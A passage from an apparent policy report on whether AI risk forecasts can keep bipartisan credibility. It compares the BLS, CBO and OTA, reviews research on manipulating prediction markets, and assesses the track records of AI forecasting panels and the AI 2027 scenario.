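These figures come from the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025), and only the Democrats' fall on accuracy is too large to attribute to chance. If people had simply believed the president's charge, Republicans should have lost the most trust. Democrats may instead have expected him to install someone who would manipulate the figures, much as their trust in the CDC fell after its leadership changed. But the dismissal can't explain the whole decline, because the share of all adults who thought the agencies respected people's privacy fell as much as the share who thought their figures were accurate.

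Investors and economists had more reason to pay attention. AP found soon after the dismissal that Wall Street still trusted the jobs data. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) report that an index of newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty rose by about 50% between the week before the dismissal and the week after. They attribute a rise of only about 9% to the dismissal in their main estimate, and calculate that this cost the economy roughly $20 billion. The cost is much less certain than the rise, because it depends on an older estimate of how output responds to the index, and the index measures news coverage rather than investment. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, has a stake in the question.

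Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, but withdrew him after some Republicans objected. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the agency in 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that BLS kept publishing bad news in the meantime, including monthly job losses. Hours before the vote, the agency announced the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

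The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* puts the share of adults who trust federal statistics at 51% in September 2026, barely changed since the previous winter. On the Bayesian account, bad news from an agency suspected of pleasing the president should have restored trust, but most people probably never noticed the revisions. The staff are also still vulnerable, since more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and Groshen fears the administration will strip job protections from the people who produce the data.

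### What the three cases can prove

One explanation for the different outcomes is that a body lasts when procedure requires its numbers and when it scores them in public.

| | OTA | CBO | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the top post | A board split evenly between the parties | Leaders of the majority in each chamber | The president, with Senate approval |
| What depends on its numbers | Nothing | Budget limits and reconciliation | Social Security increases, among much else |
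| Public check on its numbers | None comparable | Published reviews of its errors | Published revisions |
| Outcome | Lost its funding | Attacked, still used | Head dismissed, figures continue |

The hypothesis fits all three cases, but three cases prove very little. If each body had a 50% chance of surviving regardless of its design, any rule fixed in advance would still match all three outcomes one time in eight, and this rule was easy to fit because the outcomes were already known. The two bodies with a procedural role also check their numbers in public, so these cases can't show which of the two features helped them survive. OTA was also slower and smaller, which could help explain its abolition, and Congress may give formal roles only to agencies it already trusts.

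The cases also count against parts of the hypothesis. Trump cited BLS's revisions as evidence against the agency, so publishing corrections can give critics material. CBO gets some protection from printing its average error beside the latest one, which lets readers see whether a miss is unusual. The August 2025 BLS revisions were large but not unprecedented, ranking 28th among 482 releases since 1985 according to Bloom and colleagues. A legal requirement is not enough to protect a forecast either, since the administration halted the National Climate Assessment even though the law requires it. Few other decisions have to wait for that assessment.

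A procedural role ensures that a forecaster's work is used, but doesn't make it credible. The Senate rules requiring a CBO figure did not lead Republicans who rejected CBO's $3.4 trillion to raise their own estimate of the deficit. They still had to deal with CBO's figure, as did everyone who reported on the bill.

### What an AI forecasting body would need

No AI forecasting body has a role like CBO's. For one to gain it, Congress or an agency would have to make a decision depend on a forecast probability. A law might release money for cyber defence whenever an official forecast gave more than a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack above a stated cost within two years. The event would have to be easy to recognise and soon enough for the forecast to be scored. Extinction by 2100 is too distant, so the most disputed AI forecasts could not gain official standing this way.

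Congress would also have to choose one forecaster. Packard argued against OTA on the grounds that others did the same work, and a legislator who can pick between a 1% and a 10% estimate could do without either one. Public funding would address the complaint about donors. Career staff would have to set the numbers without the head's involvement, as they do at BLS.

The hardest condition is that both parties would have to want the forecast even when it hurt them. Congress met it in the 1970s, when members of both parties felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts and created the Office of Technology Assessment and the Congressional Budget Office partly in response. Legislators who now depend on the White House or the AI companies for estimates could come to feel outmatched too.

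The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could produce AI forecasts. It took on technology assessment after OTA closed, and in 2019 it set up a science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. But its leadership is now disputed too. Talking Points Memo's *Confirming Ueland Would Be ‘an Insult’* quotes a budget expert at the Center for American Progress who called Eric Ueland, the nominee to head it, "toxically partisan". The critic's opposition is unsurprising, since he works for one of Fagan's four partisan think tanks, but senators who agree with him would have reason to doubt any AI forecast published under Ueland.

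CBO could start more modestly by publishing separate projections of jobs and tax revenue under slow and rapid AI progress. Its budget work already depends on both, and it could check the projections against actual results within a few years. However, once money or regulation depended on such a forecast, politicians would have more reason to interfere with it. Those who could not change the probability might instead change what CBO had to measure, as Senate Republicans did with the tax cuts.

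## Prediction markets: manipulation, ownership and the use of odds in politics

A prediction market has no commissioner whom a president can dismiss and no staff whose political donations a press secretary can cite as evidence of bias. Traders set the price by betting against one another, and anyone who thinks it is biased can make money by correcting it. Market odds on AI might therefore stay credible to both parties even after a panel of forecasters came to be seen as partisan. This would require that rich partisans can't distort prices for long, and that people who read the odds believe this.

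### How a price becomes a probability

A price of 40 cents on a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 40%, because traders who disagree with that figure expect to profit by trading. A trader who thinks the probability is 50% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and should buy, while one who thinks it is 30% should sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

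That price need not match the average trader's belief, as the economist Charles Manski pointed out. If traders have equal budgets and each stakes everything on the side they think is underpriced, the price settles at 40 cents when 40% of them think the event is more than 40% likely. Those traders might put the chance anywhere from just over 40% to 100%, and the rest might put it anywhere from zero to just under 40%, so the average belief could be between 16% and 64%. Other economists replied that real traders hold back as their stakes grow, which brings the price much closer to an average belief that gives richer traders more weight.

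A low price, such as 5% on an AI disaster, may be too high even if nobody has tampered with it, because bettors in many markets overpay for long shots. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied betting on elections in New York between 1880 and 1944 and found that candidates whose odds were below 30% almost never won.

### Why a manipulator should lose money

Suppose the evidence justifies a price of 40 cents, and a manipulator who wants a headline buys contracts until the price reaches 50. The manipulator pays about 45 cents on average for contracts worth 40, and expects to lose about 5 cents on each. Informed traders can then sell contracts worth 40 cents for 50, which pushes the price back down. To hold the price at 50, the manipulator has to buy everything they offer, at an expected loss of 10 cents per contract.

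Manipulation may even improve the forecast. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a manipulator whose target price the other traders don't know. The chance to trade against someone willing to lose money gives the others a reason to research the question, and their research can make the average price more accurate. Traders also adjust in advance for the direction they expect the manipulator to push the price. Readers who suspect a forecaster of bias make a similar adjustment themselves, but a market price already includes it.

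The argument that traders will correct a manipulated price assumes that some of them have good information, enough money and the confidence to bet against it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, simulated a market of eleven traders with widely different beliefs and pushed the price from 50% to 55%. The traders reversed only about 40% of the push, though larger groups reversed more. When traders adopted the market price as their own estimate, they reversed none of it. A trader without private information can't tell whether a jump in the price came from a manipulator or from someone who knows something.

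### Attempts to move real markets

New York's election betting gives the longest record. In 1916 people bet about $158 million there in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic organisation, supposedly kept a betting fund. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 occasions when newspapers reported allegations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing, and tracked the odds around each one. Prices usually moved when someone alleged outright manipulation, then returned to near their earlier level within days. The effects seemed to last longer when Rhode and Strumpf included state and city races, which fewer people followed. Although the bettors were partisan, the favourite won nearly every presidential election.

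In a more recent attack, on October 15, 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on President Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. It recovered in less than an hour, so anyone who used the price as a forecast the next day was unaffected. If the trader wanted publicity, however, the attack worked, because it brought coverage in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time* for about $20,000, a tenth of what a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost.

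Outsiders can only guess at such a trader's motives, so Rhode and Strumpf also made trades of their own. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made 11 rounds of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades carried no information about the election. They totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading, and took place in the evening, when few people were watching. Other traders reversed half the effect on prices within two hours and all of it within twelve.

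Rasooly and Rozzi ran a far larger test, with less reassuring results. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 live markets on Manifold, a platform where users trade in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets, lowered it by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time other traders had reversed only 44% of the initial gap.

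The markets were small, with 27 traders each on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a presidential contract with millions of dollars behind it. But in a follow-up on 110 markets that used real money, in the form of a currency convertible into dollars, they spent an average of $15.72 per market, and their trades again had a lasting effect on prices over the days they tracked.

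### Manipulators in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers control who the manipulators are and what they gain. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some traders a bonus that rose with the market price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders knew the bonus rewarded a higher price and allowed for it, and the price was no less accurate. In a later experiment, Oprea and colleagues added observers who had to guess the outcome from the market, and paid manipulators for misleading them. The observers guessed as well as they did without manipulators.

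In *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) made the manipulator's job much easier. Eight traders each received a hint about whether an event would happen, and each hint had a two-thirds chance of being right. Observers watched the trading and invested according to how likely they thought the event was, much as a government might divide its budget between threats. The manipulator knew the true outcome, held a third of the money in the market, and earned more the more the observers invested wrongly. Trading losses did not reduce the manipulator's earnings.

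Without a manipulator, prices followed the traders' combined hints fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 in two versions of the market. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Observers with no experience tended to invest in the wrong outcome and did worse than chance. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, contrary to the expectation that they would lose money. The unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, and the best-paid observers relied on them rather than on the price. Deck and colleagues ran each version only once and designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, so it shows that a market can fail but not how often real markets do.

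| Test | Traders | Information besides the price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode and Strumpf, Iowa, 2000 | About 1,000 active investors | Polls and a second market on the same election | Push gone within 12 hours |
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006 | Small laboratory groups | Everyone knew which way the manipulators leaned | Accuracy unharmed |
| Deck and colleagues, 2013 | Eight traders and a manipulator with a third of the money | Weak private hints | Price told observers nothing |
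| Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025 | 27 per market on average | A Metaculus forecast in 9% of markets | 56% of the push left after 60 days |

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how many traders were present and what they knew apart from the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's sample, traders reversed 33% of the push within a week in markets with more traders than the median, and 17% in markets with fewer. They reversed 47% when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question and 23% when it did not, although that difference could be due to chance. An independent forecast gives traders a reason to think the price is wrong.

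The size of the push also matters, because traders are likely to correct a 44-point fall in three minutes, which looks absurd, but may mistake a move from 30% to 35% for news. The older tests could also have missed a small lasting effect, because Rhode and Strumpf studied 11 rounds of trades and Rasooly and Rozzi 817 markets.

### Manipulation, insider trading and honest bets

A manipulator, an insider and a rich person with a strong opinion look alike to outside observers, because each makes a large purchase on one side of the market.

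| | What the trader wants | Usual effect on the price | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | To mislead people who read the price | Moves it away from the evidence | Readers act on a false number |
| Insider trading | To profit from information that the trader has a duty to protect | Moves it toward the truth | Other traders lose money unfairly, and employers lose control of secrets |
| Honest large bet | To profit from the trader's own judgment | Depends on whether the trader is right | Readers may take one person's opinion for a crowd's |

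The closest thing to a proven case of manipulation in a modern presidential market occurred in 2012 on Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained every transaction in that market for *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. One account lost almost $7 million betting on Mitt Romney and supplied a third of the money behind him in the final two weeks. On Election Day the trader placed huge standing orders that kept Romney's price above about 30 and Barack Obama's below about 70. As news came in, Obama's price rose on the rival exchange Betfair but hardly moved on Intrade. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the Intrade price down, then withdrew at about 9 p.m. Eastern, just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls. Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to the Betfair level.

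Rothschild and Sethi consider three motives. A trader who simply expected Romney to win could have bought the same bet for less on Betfair, though Americans would have found that difficult. A trader protecting investments that would lose value if Romney won would have found the bet a poor hedge, since share prices barely responded to the candidates' chances that year. Rothschild and Sethi think the most plausible motive was to keep up the morale, donations and turnout of Romney's supporters, but they cannot prove it. They doubt the attempt worked, because anyone could compare prices on the two exchanges, and people on social media were already pointing out the odd orders.

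The same data show how a market full of partisans can still be accurate. Of the traders who bet on Obama or Romney, 87% only ever bet in one direction. Accounts that would back either man made up about 6% of traders and 15% of the trading. Yet the market's forecast was as well calibrated as the best combinations of polls. A trader who loses money has less to bet with next time. Participants in most AI forecasting groups don't lose influence by being wrong, so those groups cannot make the same case to a suspicious legislator.

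In October 2024, another large bettor bought so many contracts on Donald Trump at Polymarket that Trump's odds rose well above what polls suggested. Many observers suspected a campaign to make Trump look like the winner, perhaps with foreign money behind it. The buyer was a Frenchman, but according to *When Predictions Become News*, he had commissioned his own polls and seems to have wanted only to make money. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had tried to buy without moving the price, whereas a manipulator would have wanted to move it. Trump won, and the Frenchman made tens of millions of dollars. His winning doesn't prove that his estimate was sound, since a bet at 60% can be a mistake and still pay off, but nobody has shown that he was trying to mislead anyone.

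The investigations before the 2026 midterm elections mostly concerned insiders. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Shana Bautista, a former FBI official, leads a team of 16 at Polymarket and receives hundreds of automatic alerts a day. An unnamed source said Polymarket had referred at least two cases to its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Polymarket's rival Kalshi had fined several candidates for betting on themselves and blocked dozens of campaign workers from trading, though one worker told NPR they had got around the block. NPR had earlier found campaign staff who made thousands of dollars by trading on private polls.

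These cases raise questions of fairness more than accuracy, because a staff member who buys after seeing a favorable private poll makes the price a better forecast. A candidate who buys contracts on their own victory is harder to classify, since they may have inside knowledge but also want to look like a winner. Polymarket's investigations do not show that anyone distorted the odds on a midterm race, but they cover only what the company chose to look for and disclose, and it has a commercial interest in appearing well policed.

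### Accurate prices that people ignore

Suspicion of manipulation can also damage a market, even if no manipulator is trading. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this with groups of eight traders and four "managers", who watched the prices and then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points for the right policy, lost 400 for a wrong one and gained 100 for keeping the status quo. A manager should therefore follow the market whenever it is right more than 62.5% of the time.

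In half of the sessions, managers knew only that there was a 50% chance that two of the traders wanted to mislead them. When those traders had no such motive, the highest price pointed to the right policy more than 90% of the time. The managers still gave up 37% of what they could have gained, because they often chose the status quo or voted against the market. When the traders did want to mislead them, the highest price still pointed to the right policy 68% of the time, so managers would have gained on average by following it.

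Choo and colleagues found that the managers were more suspicious than the evidence justified. If they had weighed the chance of manipulation correctly, they would have followed the price. Their suspicion therefore differs from that of a legislator who rationally discounts a forecaster who may be biased. An exchange could reduce manipulation to almost nothing and still fail to persuade officials who had heard that it was common. The managers were volunteers playing for small sums. A real official would have other evidence, but would also have to explain a decision to people who distrust betting.

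Choo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu (2020). When some participants had a motive to mislead the others, markets produced better answers than group discussion, but participants and outside observers trusted the discussion more. People seem to want reasons from other people, as Karger suspected when he contrasted intelligence analysts with a black-box number.

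### The market that senators stopped in a day

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a prediction market on economic and military events in the Middle East, called the Policy Analysis Market. On July 28, 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, issued a press release calling for an immediate halt to the "Terror Market". The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before trading had begun.

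The senators objected that the government would be letting people profit from death and disaster. The market had no record to criticise, and the decision did not depend on whether its forecasts would have been good. Economists did raise that question, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, warned that manipulation in a market with few participants could create a "false sense of security" or a false alarm. The senators were also partly wrong about the project. Rasooly and Rozzi note that traders could not have bet on where or when terrorists would strike.

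Opposition to the project was bipartisan. Republicans held the White House and the Senate, and John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also wanted it stopped. A government market on deaths from AI would probably meet the same reaction from both parties. Forecasting platforms avoid this problem because their users earn points rather than money when a prediction of disaster comes true.

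### Owners, regulators and party

Market odds could also come to be seen as a Republican product. In August 2025 Polymarket announced an investment from 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, and gave him a place on its advisory board. He is also a former adviser to its rival Kalshi. In October 2025 Trump Media, which runs the president's social network, announced plans to offer prediction contracts there.

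The exchanges' legal position also improved after the presidency changed hands. Intrade closed its American accounts in December 2012, after the CFTC sued it, and stopped trading altogether a few months later. In 2022 Polymarket paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty and shut out American users. Under President Biden, the commission then refused to let Kalshi offer contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi won in federal court in September 2024, and the commission dropped its appeal in May 2025, after Trump returned to office. A judge appointed by Biden made the ruling that opened the market, although a Democrat could see the dropped appeal as a favour to the president's family.

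States now argue that election contracts are gambling and that state law applies to them, while the exchanges say they answer only to the CFTC. The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) accuses the exchanges of dodging state rules. NPR reports that the CFTC has done little policing and has mostly left it to the companies. The CFTC answers to a president whose son has a stake in one of the companies it is supposed to regulate. As with the critics' case against METR, the tie is real but does not show that anyone has improperly influenced a decision.

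The owners of an exchange choose which contracts to offer, how to word them and whom to investigate, although they don't set prices and they collect fees whichever side wins. Those choices matter more for AI than for elections, because officials certify an election winner, whereas the exchange may have to decide whether an AI system "caused" a disaster.

Evidence on whether the parties trust odds differently is mostly anecdotal. It suggests that people distrust odds that go against them. In 1916 Democrats claimed that money was going to Wall Street to make Woodrow Wilson look like a loser. In 2004 a writer for the conservative *National Review* accused traders of pushing down Bush's price to help John Kerry, and some people blamed the liberal financier George Soros. In 2024 the price favoured Trump, and the suspicion came from his opponents.

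People can also trust odds too much. Spencer Pratt, a Republican, lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026 after prediction markets had favoured him to reach the general election. Right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Some of the misleading posts carried labels disclosing a paid partnership with an exchange. Kalshi has since told its paid partners not to question official results. A candidate with a 75% chance should lose one time in four, so a single upset is not evidence of fraud or a bad market.

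People in both parties are uneasy about the exchanges. Most Americans oppose betting on elections, The Straits Times reports, and PBS News' *2026's elections could test how skyrocketing trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reports that officials fear the money will further damage confidence in elections. Just before the midterms, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, asked Kalshi and Polymarket how they stop insider trading, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Warren and Curtis Press Kalshi and Polymarket on Election Trading*.

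The exchanges' Republican connections may not make their odds on AI more persuasive to Republicans. On the Bayesian account, a high price for an AI disaster on Polymarket would count as a report against the suspected lean, but only if legislators knew who owned Polymarket and believed that the owners influenced the price. Anyone who believed that would have reason to distrust its prices generally. Manifold's users might instead be suspected of leaning Democratic. An informal survey, which Rasooly and Rozzi treat with caution, found that they were much more likely to vote Democratic than Republican, and that many were interested in effective altruism.

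### Odds on AI risk

Contracts on AI risk have most of the features that make a market easy to move. Many of the Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi tested concerned AI. They excluded questions resolving after 2025 because these are less typical of other platforms, but noted that very distant questions may be easier to manipulate. Their 60-day result may therefore understate the problem for questions about 2030 or 2040.

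Long waits for a payout discourage the traders who would normally correct a price. If an AI disaster by the end of 2030 has a 5% chance but a $1 contract on it trades at 10 cents, betting against it costs 90 cents and brings back 95 cents on average after four years, a return of about 1.4% a year. A trader could probably earn more on a government bond, so the price stays wrong. Some exchanges pay interest on money tied up in contracts, which helps, but the trader still takes a risk for a small gain. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it would happen. The price of such a contract mostly reflects what people will pay to make a point or to resell it.

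Contracts about AI companies resolve sooner but raise the problem of insider trading. When Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing training in October 2026, some Anthropic employees must have known far more than the traders did. An employee who traded on that knowledge would have made the odds more accurate. But a campaigner who wanted a pause to seem likely, or a competitor who wanted Anthropic to seem unreliable, could also have moved the price by trading. A congressional aide who sees the 40% can't tell whether insiders or manipulators moved the price, and a legislator who dislikes the number can always claim that someone manipulated it.

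If the difference that Rasooly and Rozzi found for questions on Metaculus is real, independent forecasts are the best available protection for small AI markets from manipulation. Markets would then be a poor replacement for forecasting platforms that have lost credibility, because traders who stop believing Metaculus, or the AI measurements that METR publishes, have less reason to bet against a manipulated price.

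Journalists and officials can also protect themselves by comparing exchanges, as people did in 2012, and by quoting a monthly average instead of the latest price. A 44-point crash that lasts an hour changes a monthly average by less than a tenth of a point. But a 5-point push like those on Manifold would still shift it by more than 3 points, because traders reverse so little of it within a month.

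## The AI forecasters' own record: accuracy, errors, safeguards and use by governments

Independent forecasts can protect a small market from manipulation only if traders have reason to believe the forecasters. AI risk forecasters now have a short record, which includes scored predictions, corrected mistakes and one public change of mind.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 experts and 89 superforecasters together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months they argued about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and could win money by persuading one another. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts.

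The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other to change its forecasts much. The researchers think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. People very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

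This looks much like Kahan's identity account, but without a political party. The institute also reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore partly reflects how dangerous the forecaster thinks the world is in general.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

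| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four mostly reflect the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models, so they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

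Experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate across all the scored questions, partly because experts were further off on green technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to quote a panel's median instead of its best-known member's forecast.

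The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about catastrophe. The accuracy scores are therefore almost no help to a legislator choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

### The survey and the panel

The 2023 AI Impacts survey's median estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster is older and less reliable than its fame suggests. Only about one in seven invited researchers replied, and their answers depended on the wording. Some respondents were asked only about extinction or a similar disaster caused by a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Wording also changed forecasts of AI progress. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they put the date for an even chance of machines being able to do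 every occupation at 2116.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has largely replaced that survey as a source of current figures. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its members about once a month. It pays experts $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accuracy. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity:

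| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't show that experts have become less worried since the tournament, when the median was 12%. The panel includes many economists and policy researchers, and its forecasts depend on the pace of progress.

The same survey asked for forecasts about smaller disasters, which people will be able to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, whom sceptics usually cite for their low estimates of extinction, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts of the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026. Experts expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid,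 so it will soon be possible to measure their accuracy on a question about harm.

Most of the panel's checkable misses so far have been underestimates of AI's abilities, as in the tournament. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that by December AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

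Forecasts that repeatedly miss in the same direction are direct evidence of bias, which critics of the AI risk network have lacked. But the network's best-known panels have underestimated AI, the opposite of the exaggeration that David Sacks and others allege. Their forecasts of harm could still be exaggerated, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how likely it is to kill people.

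Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters on the panel both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, whose tournament forecasts had been further off, raised theirs about twice as much.

The panel's medians can hide wide disagreement. In 2025 the institute asked whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

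### Testing the safeguards

An adversarial collaboration is supposed to show that a forecast does not come from one camp. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for its study of AI risk, half worried and half sceptical. The worried group consisted of experts on the subject, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

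The study found that much of the disagreement between the two groups came from broad differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. This helps a legislator understand why the numbers differ, but it offers little hope that the groups will agree on one soon.

Correcting mistakes in public is another safeguard, and the panel had to use it within weeks of publishing its first results. Its paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the experts had answered a different question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) quotes the question as asking what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description.

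The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. Their answer to the panel's question should be 17% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%). The institute chose a question it could score later, then reported the answers as though it had asked the simpler one.

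The institute corrected its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics thanked the institute, but a copy of the paper with the old wording is still online, and nobody can recover how the experts would have answered a direct question. The critics found the mistake on a forum for the movement that Republicans accuse of controlling this research, so readers there were evidently willing to check the work of an institute funded by the movement's donors.

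In early 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to another summary, in which the institute had called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on AI systems overtaking human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the summary left out the full report's warning that forecasters disagreed about what such a result would mean. Some who expected an early AI win thought the test favoured machines. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to play down its competitors, but the omission was real and made the finding sound more exciting than the report supported.

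### AI 2027 and its moving date

*AI 2027* reached an unusually varied audience when it came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to their website within weeks. Kokotajlo appeared on a *New York Times* podcast and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The title of AI 2027 gave many readers the impression that its writers were predicting superhuman AI in 2027, but that was only the year they thought most likely. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029, which is the median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining this.

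The medians became later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists when two of the forecasters expected artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
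| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, a mistake that the project's own choice of title had made easy.

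On the Bayesian account, a group suspected of alarmism should gain credibility when it announces that the danger is further away than it thought. Some critics drew the opposite conclusion. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that national policy rested on an idea "never grounded in a sound analysis of AI", and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Sacks, the administration's leading voice on AI, was already unsympathetic. In August 2025 he had argued that people remained in control of the technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

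Krishnan's reaction needn't have been partisan, since someone who took the scenario as a firm prediction of 2027 would reasonably think less of its writers when the date moved. Marcus also had a complaint distinct from the usual charge of left-wing alarmism. He thought *AI 2027* worked as marketing for companies such as OpenAI by persuading investors that powerful AI was close.

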